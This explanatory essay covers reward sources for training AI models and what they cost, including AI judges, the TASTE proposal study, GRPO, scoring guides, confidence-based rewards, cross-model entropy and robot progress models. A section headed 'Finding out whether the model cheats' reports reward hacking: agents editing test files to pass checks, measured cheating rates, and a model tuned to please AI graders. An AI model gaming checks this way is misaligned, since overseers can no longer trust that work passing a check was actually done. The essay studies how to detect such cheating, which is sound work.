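For summaries, the cheaper AI labels were about as good as human ones. Google's AI judge agreed with people on about 78% of pairs, close to the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time.

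People still have to measure how often the AI judge agrees with humans on each new kind of task. Estimating this rate to within five percentage points takes about 384 human comparisons. At 2.3 minutes each, that is 15 hours of work, or $460 to $1,300 at $31 to $90 an hour. Labeling all of Stiennon and colleagues' training pairs by hand took about 170 times as long. Measuring agreement once isn't enough, though, because the policy changes during training and the judge then has to score kinds of text it hasn't been tested on.

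### Judging 92 pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on a much harder task, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

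Before the discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points more than the other, and they limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' labels |
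|---|---|
| Another researcher who had scored both proposals (50 pairs) | 83% |
| Other researchers, with a separately drawn score for each proposal (85 pairs) | 77% |
| Fable 5, maximum reasoning effort | 60% |
| Fable 5, low reasoning effort | 48% |
| Weakest model | About 41% |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best of the 19 models tested. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

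Part of the problem is that the judges respond to things they should ignore. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

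Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 judged 69% of the other 74 pairs correctly. If this figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, the model got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs right. A policy trained on the model's labels for those 18 pairs would learn to write the proposals that researchers like less.

Collecting more cheap AI labels cannot fix this, because a judge with a fixed bias makes the same mistake on every similar pair, and the reward model learns the bias. If the errors were random, seven or eight AI labels could replace one expert label at a far lower price, because by the information formula from the first section, a label that is right 77% of the time carries 0.22 bits and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits.

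A reader in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final labels, while the models had not. A co-author agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion, and also argued that a reasoning model should be able to get at least as much from its thinking time as from a staged conversation. Another reader pointed out that each person had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models had used few tokens and could not search the web, so both might do better with more time.

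Each expert researcher spent two and a half hours on every five questions. With four researchers per question, the work took about 90 hours. At $90 an hour, that comes to $8,100, or $88 for each pair in the final test. An audit with 384 pairs would cost about $34,000 at this rate. Auditing research proposals therefore costs at least 25 times as much as auditing summaries, and the AI judge is much less reliable on proposals.

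AI judges may also favour answers that resemble their own, a tendency known as self-preference. Training with such a judge will reward these answers even when a person's answer is better, and an audit that compares only AI answers may not reveal this bias.

### Checks that people write once

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. A person writes the check once, and a computer can apply it to any number of attempts.

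Many language models now learn from such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, and the program computes

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ**

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts pass a test and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful attempt gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58.

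If all attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. If the model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, 64 attempts will all fail about half the time. As the model improves, it starts to solve some tasks every time, so people have to keep writing new checks, just as they have to keep comparing clips.

Running a check can also be expensive. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored AI models on eight open research tasks by the results of the experiments they designed. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100 GPU. At an assumed $2 an hour, a 40-hour run costs $80, nearly as much as an hour of expert work.

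In this test, the best model needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. This contrasts sharply with the TASTE results, though the two tests measure different skills. A model can be good at designing experiments when it can see the results and still be poor at judging a written proposal without them. A laboratory that wants to automate research can use automatic rewards to train models to design experiments, but it still needs people to train or test how well they judge proposals.

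### When a checker pays for itself

Whether a check saves money depends on how many attempts it will score. Suppose it costs C to write, a person would cost h per attempt, and people still audit a share s of the attempts. The check pays for itself after

**N = C / (h (1 − s))**

attempts. In the following table, a person needs 15 minutes to judge an attempt and earns $90 an hour, so h is $22.50. People audit 5% of the attempts. The costs are the 2026 wages and prices from the first section, mostly from Barber and Denain's interviews.

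| What people build | Cost per task | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide that takes an expert four hours | $360 | 17 |
| Training task at the top of the usual price range | $2,000 | 94 |
| The same task in a $300,000 software replica shared by 100 tasks | $5,000 | 234 |
| Rare, complex software task | $20,000 | 936 |
| $2,000 task in a $300,000 replica shared by 10 tasks | $32,000 | 1,498 |

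Mechanize assumed five training runs of 64 attempts each, or 320 attempts in all. With that many attempts, the first three kinds of task recover their cost, but the last two do not. An expensive replica of a product such as Slack is worth building only if many tasks use it.

The result is very different when judging is quick. If each video comparison costs 10 cents, a $360 check would break even only after about 3,800 attempts.

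The formula also assumes that without the check, a person would judge every attempt. But a reward model can generalize from a few labels, as in the Atari experiments, where people saw less than 1% of what the agents did. Compared with a reward model, a check has to justify its cost more by its accuracy than by the labels it saves. Its great advantage is that it doesn't drift when the policy starts to produce unfamiliar answers.

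### Scoring guides

A financial memo has no unit test, but an expert can list what a good one must contain. An AI model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the program computes

**score = Σ wᵢ cᵢ / Σ wᵢ**

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A guide might give 5 points for the correct cash flow, 3 for naming the largest risk and 2 for a clear recommendation. A memo that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7.

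The scoring guide divides a vague judgement into smaller questions that an AI judge can answer more reliably. The criteria still depend on human work, and the AI judge applies them to every attempt, so errors can come from either. If the judge errs independently on 5% of criteria, it will make at least one error in about 40% of the attempts it scores against ten criteria, though a single error usually changes the score only a little. A missing criterion does more damage because it affects every attempt. For example, if the guide does not penalize invented figures, the model can invent them without losing points.

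### Finding out whether the model cheats

A model can satisfy a check without doing the task, for instance by editing the test file. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in training. Suppose a model solves a difficult task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats successfully in 8%. In 64 attempts, it would succeed honestly about once and by cheating about five times. All these successes receive the same reward, so about 80% of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. The 8% comes from tests of a finished model, and the rate during training may be higher or lower.

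AI graders are open to a similar problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits what one would expect of a model trained against AI graders for too long.

Auditors should read attempts that passed, because only these can teach the model to cheat. If 8% of the passing attempts are cheats, reading 36 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes each, that takes nine hours and costs $810 at $90 an hour. If only 1% are cheats, the same chance requires reading 299 attempts, which takes about 75 hours and costs about $6,700. When auditors find a cheat, someone also has to fix the check and may have to rerun part of the training.

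### Confidence, entropy and agreement

Some methods compute a reward from the language model's own probabilities, or from several of its answers to a question, without using a judge or a check. Like the rewards used for exploration, these rewards are intrinsic, but they encourage certainty instead of novelty.

Majority voting is the simplest version. The model answers the same question many times, and each attempt earns

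**r = 1 if its answer is the most common one, otherwise 0**

*TTRL* (2025) used this reward to train one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on the questions from a mathematics competition, without showing it the answers. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Another reward favours low entropy. Before each token, the model assigns a probability p to every token it could write next. The entropy Hₜ = −Σ p ln p is high when it considers many tokens plausible, and the reward for a text of T tokens is

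**r = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ**

RENT, a method from 2025, uses this reward. A related method called Intuitor measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which all V possible tokens are equally likely:

**r = −(1/(T·V)) Σ Σ ln(V · p)**

The inner sum runs over all V tokens and the outer one over all positions in the text.

For example, suppose only four tokens are possible. If the model gives each of them 25%, the entropy is 1.39 and Intuitor's reward is 0. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the reward rises to 2.08. None of these formulas uses the correct answer. Even so, a model trained on mathematics with Intuitor did about as well on mathematics tests as one trained with known answers, and it improved more at programming.

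### Confident errors and lost variety

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) calls rewards that depend only on the model's own outputs self-referential. If a model is confidently wrong, training on these rewards makes it more confident in its wrong answers.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. Among 64 attempts, the correct answer wins the vote about 93% of the time, so training pushes the model towards it. If the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 93% of the time, and training makes the model stop giving the correct one. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy stays at about 50%, but the model now gives the same answer every time it attempts a question.

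This method works better in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts can be selected if no single wrong answer appears more often. Training may then raise accuracy on that question from 30% to nearly 100%. This helps a user who asks only once, but the model could already sometimes produce the answer before training.

Training on agreement may also make the model lose alternatives it needs. A model that solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. After this training, it may give the same answer all ten times, and if that answer is wrong, the extra attempts don't help. Evol-RL, another method that Gorbett and Shirazi describe, adds a reward for novel answers to counter this loss of variety.

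*Spurious Rewards* (2025) shows how hard it is to interpret the gains. A Qwen mathematics model improved by 29.1 percentage points on a standard test when trained with known answers, and still improved by 21.4 points when rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. Models from other families often gained nothing from such rewards. An experiment on one model family without a random-reward control is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward itself taught the model anything.

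### Asking a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi's own method, cross-model entropy or CME, replaces the model's confidence in itself with a second model's view. The policy writes an answer, and a verifier from a different family of models calculates how likely it would have been to write each token:

**CMEₜ = −ln φ(token t, given the question and all earlier tokens)**

Here φ is the verifier's probability. The reward is −CMEₜ, so the policy receives a higher reward for text to which the verifier assigns a higher probability. In one example, a thoughtful answer had an average CME of 0.6 and an empty one 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 3%.

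The verifier needs no training and works for open questions on which a majority vote is impossible. It also scores each token separately, so the policy learns which part of an answer was unlikely. If the two models divide text into different tokens, the program matches the tokens by their characters.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on questions from a public collection, ignoring its preference labels. Two AI judges compared the trained models' answers to 805 new questions with those of their original versions. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. The gains were largest for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions before this training. Models that had already learned to do so won only 52.5% and 53.3% of comparisons.

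The researchers also gave the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model different verifiers.

| Verifier | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the official instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The starting model itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Largest verifier, from Google's Gemma family | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Training with a random network gave more than a quarter of the improvement over the starting model that training with the largest verifier gave, so some of the gain does not come from judging quality. A capable verifier clearly helps, but the resulting model was still much worse than the version Qwen's developers had trained with conventional methods.

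Gorbett and Shirazi report that CME also beat RENT on all three models they compared, but this comparison needs repeating. Before any extra training, one model beat an older version of itself 92.8% of the time. After training with RENT, it was about equal to its starting point but beat the older version only 67% of the time, which is hard to reconcile. Gorbett and Shirazi also state in their limitations that they did not run RENT directly.

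CME can reinforce errors too, if the verifier shares them. A standard identity shows another weakness. Averaged over the policy's own texts,

**expected CME = D(π ‖ φ) + H(π)**

where D measures how far the policy π is from the verifier and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The policy can therefore raise its reward by becoming more like the verifier or by becoming less varied. In the extreme, it would write only the one text that the verifier finds most likely. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see such a collapse, but they did not test long training runs. Their token-by-token version also doesn't follow this identity exactly.

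All these rewards reduce the need for human labels during training, but they make an independent test more important because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. For questions with known answers, developers can use an existing test without extra human work. If experts must write new answers at about $200 each, as in the OpenAI project described earlier, a 100-question test costs about $20,000 and measures accuracy only to within ten percentage points. For open questions, the audit takes about 15 hours of comparisons, as it does for an AI judge. Gorbett and Shirazi used no human ratings, so their win rates depend on AI feedback.

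### Scoring a robot's progress

Robots need a different source of reward because unit tests can't be applied to camera images. HIL-SERL uses a success classifier, which detects whether the robot has finished the task but not whether it is getting closer. A progress model estimates how far the task has advanced. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to build one.

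The way to replace human labels that takes the least work is to use a ready-made model that has learned to connect images with text. The model converts the camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into lists of numbers, and the robot is rewarded according to how similar the lists are. TOPReward instead asks a vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Neither method needs labels for the new task, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the scores reflect general associations and are not calibrated measures of progress. They often need rescaling, thresholds or careful prompts before a robot can learn from them.

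Other progress models learn from recordings of successful attempts. If a demonstration lasts 20 seconds, the program can label the image at 5 seconds as 25% complete and the one at 15 seconds as 75%. This turns one demonstration into hundreds of labels. But the labels rise with time even when the demonstrator waits or drops an object, so the model learns to treat these moments as progress. In reward sketching, a person corrects for this by drawing a rough curve of progress instead of labelling every moment.

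Vision-language models can also provide comparisons. RL-VLM-F uses one to pick which of two images shows more progress, then trains a reward model on its choices. For simulators, language models can write the reward as a program that reads the positions of objects. The program is precise and easy to inspect, but it needs exact positions, which a real kitchen doesn't supply.

A single image can be ambiguous. For example, a closed drawer may mean that the robot has not started or that it has put the spoon inside and finished. Models that process a longer stretch of video can tell the difference, but those that need the whole attempt can score it only after it ends.

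How the program turns progress into a reward matters as much as the estimate of progress. If the robot receives its progress score as a reward at every step, staying at 90% forever earns a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, while finishing ends the attempt with a last reward of 1. The robot does better by never finishing, which is the positive circuits problem again. Rewarding the change in progress mostly avoids this, because a robot that opens and closes a drawer gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3. But errors can add up. If a model judges 100 successive changes with a typical independent error of 2 percentage points each, the total is typically off by about 20 points.

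Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a model that measures progress accurately and one that trains good policies. An inaccurate reward can still improve a policy, and an accurate one may be too slow or unstable to control a robot. An audit therefore has to check both the model's scores and the finished policy's attempts. Checking the attempts is cheap, since a person marking 100 of them as successes or failures at 30 seconds each, including the reset, would take 50 minutes and cost $26 at $31 an hour.

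The possible saving during training is harder to estimate. HIL-SERL's success classifier took an operator about five minutes to set up, while practice took about two hours, so replacing the classifier with a ready-made model would save about 4% of the total time. A progress reward could save much more if it shortened practice or could be used to trigger calls to the operator, but somebody would still have to reset the scene and prevent damage.
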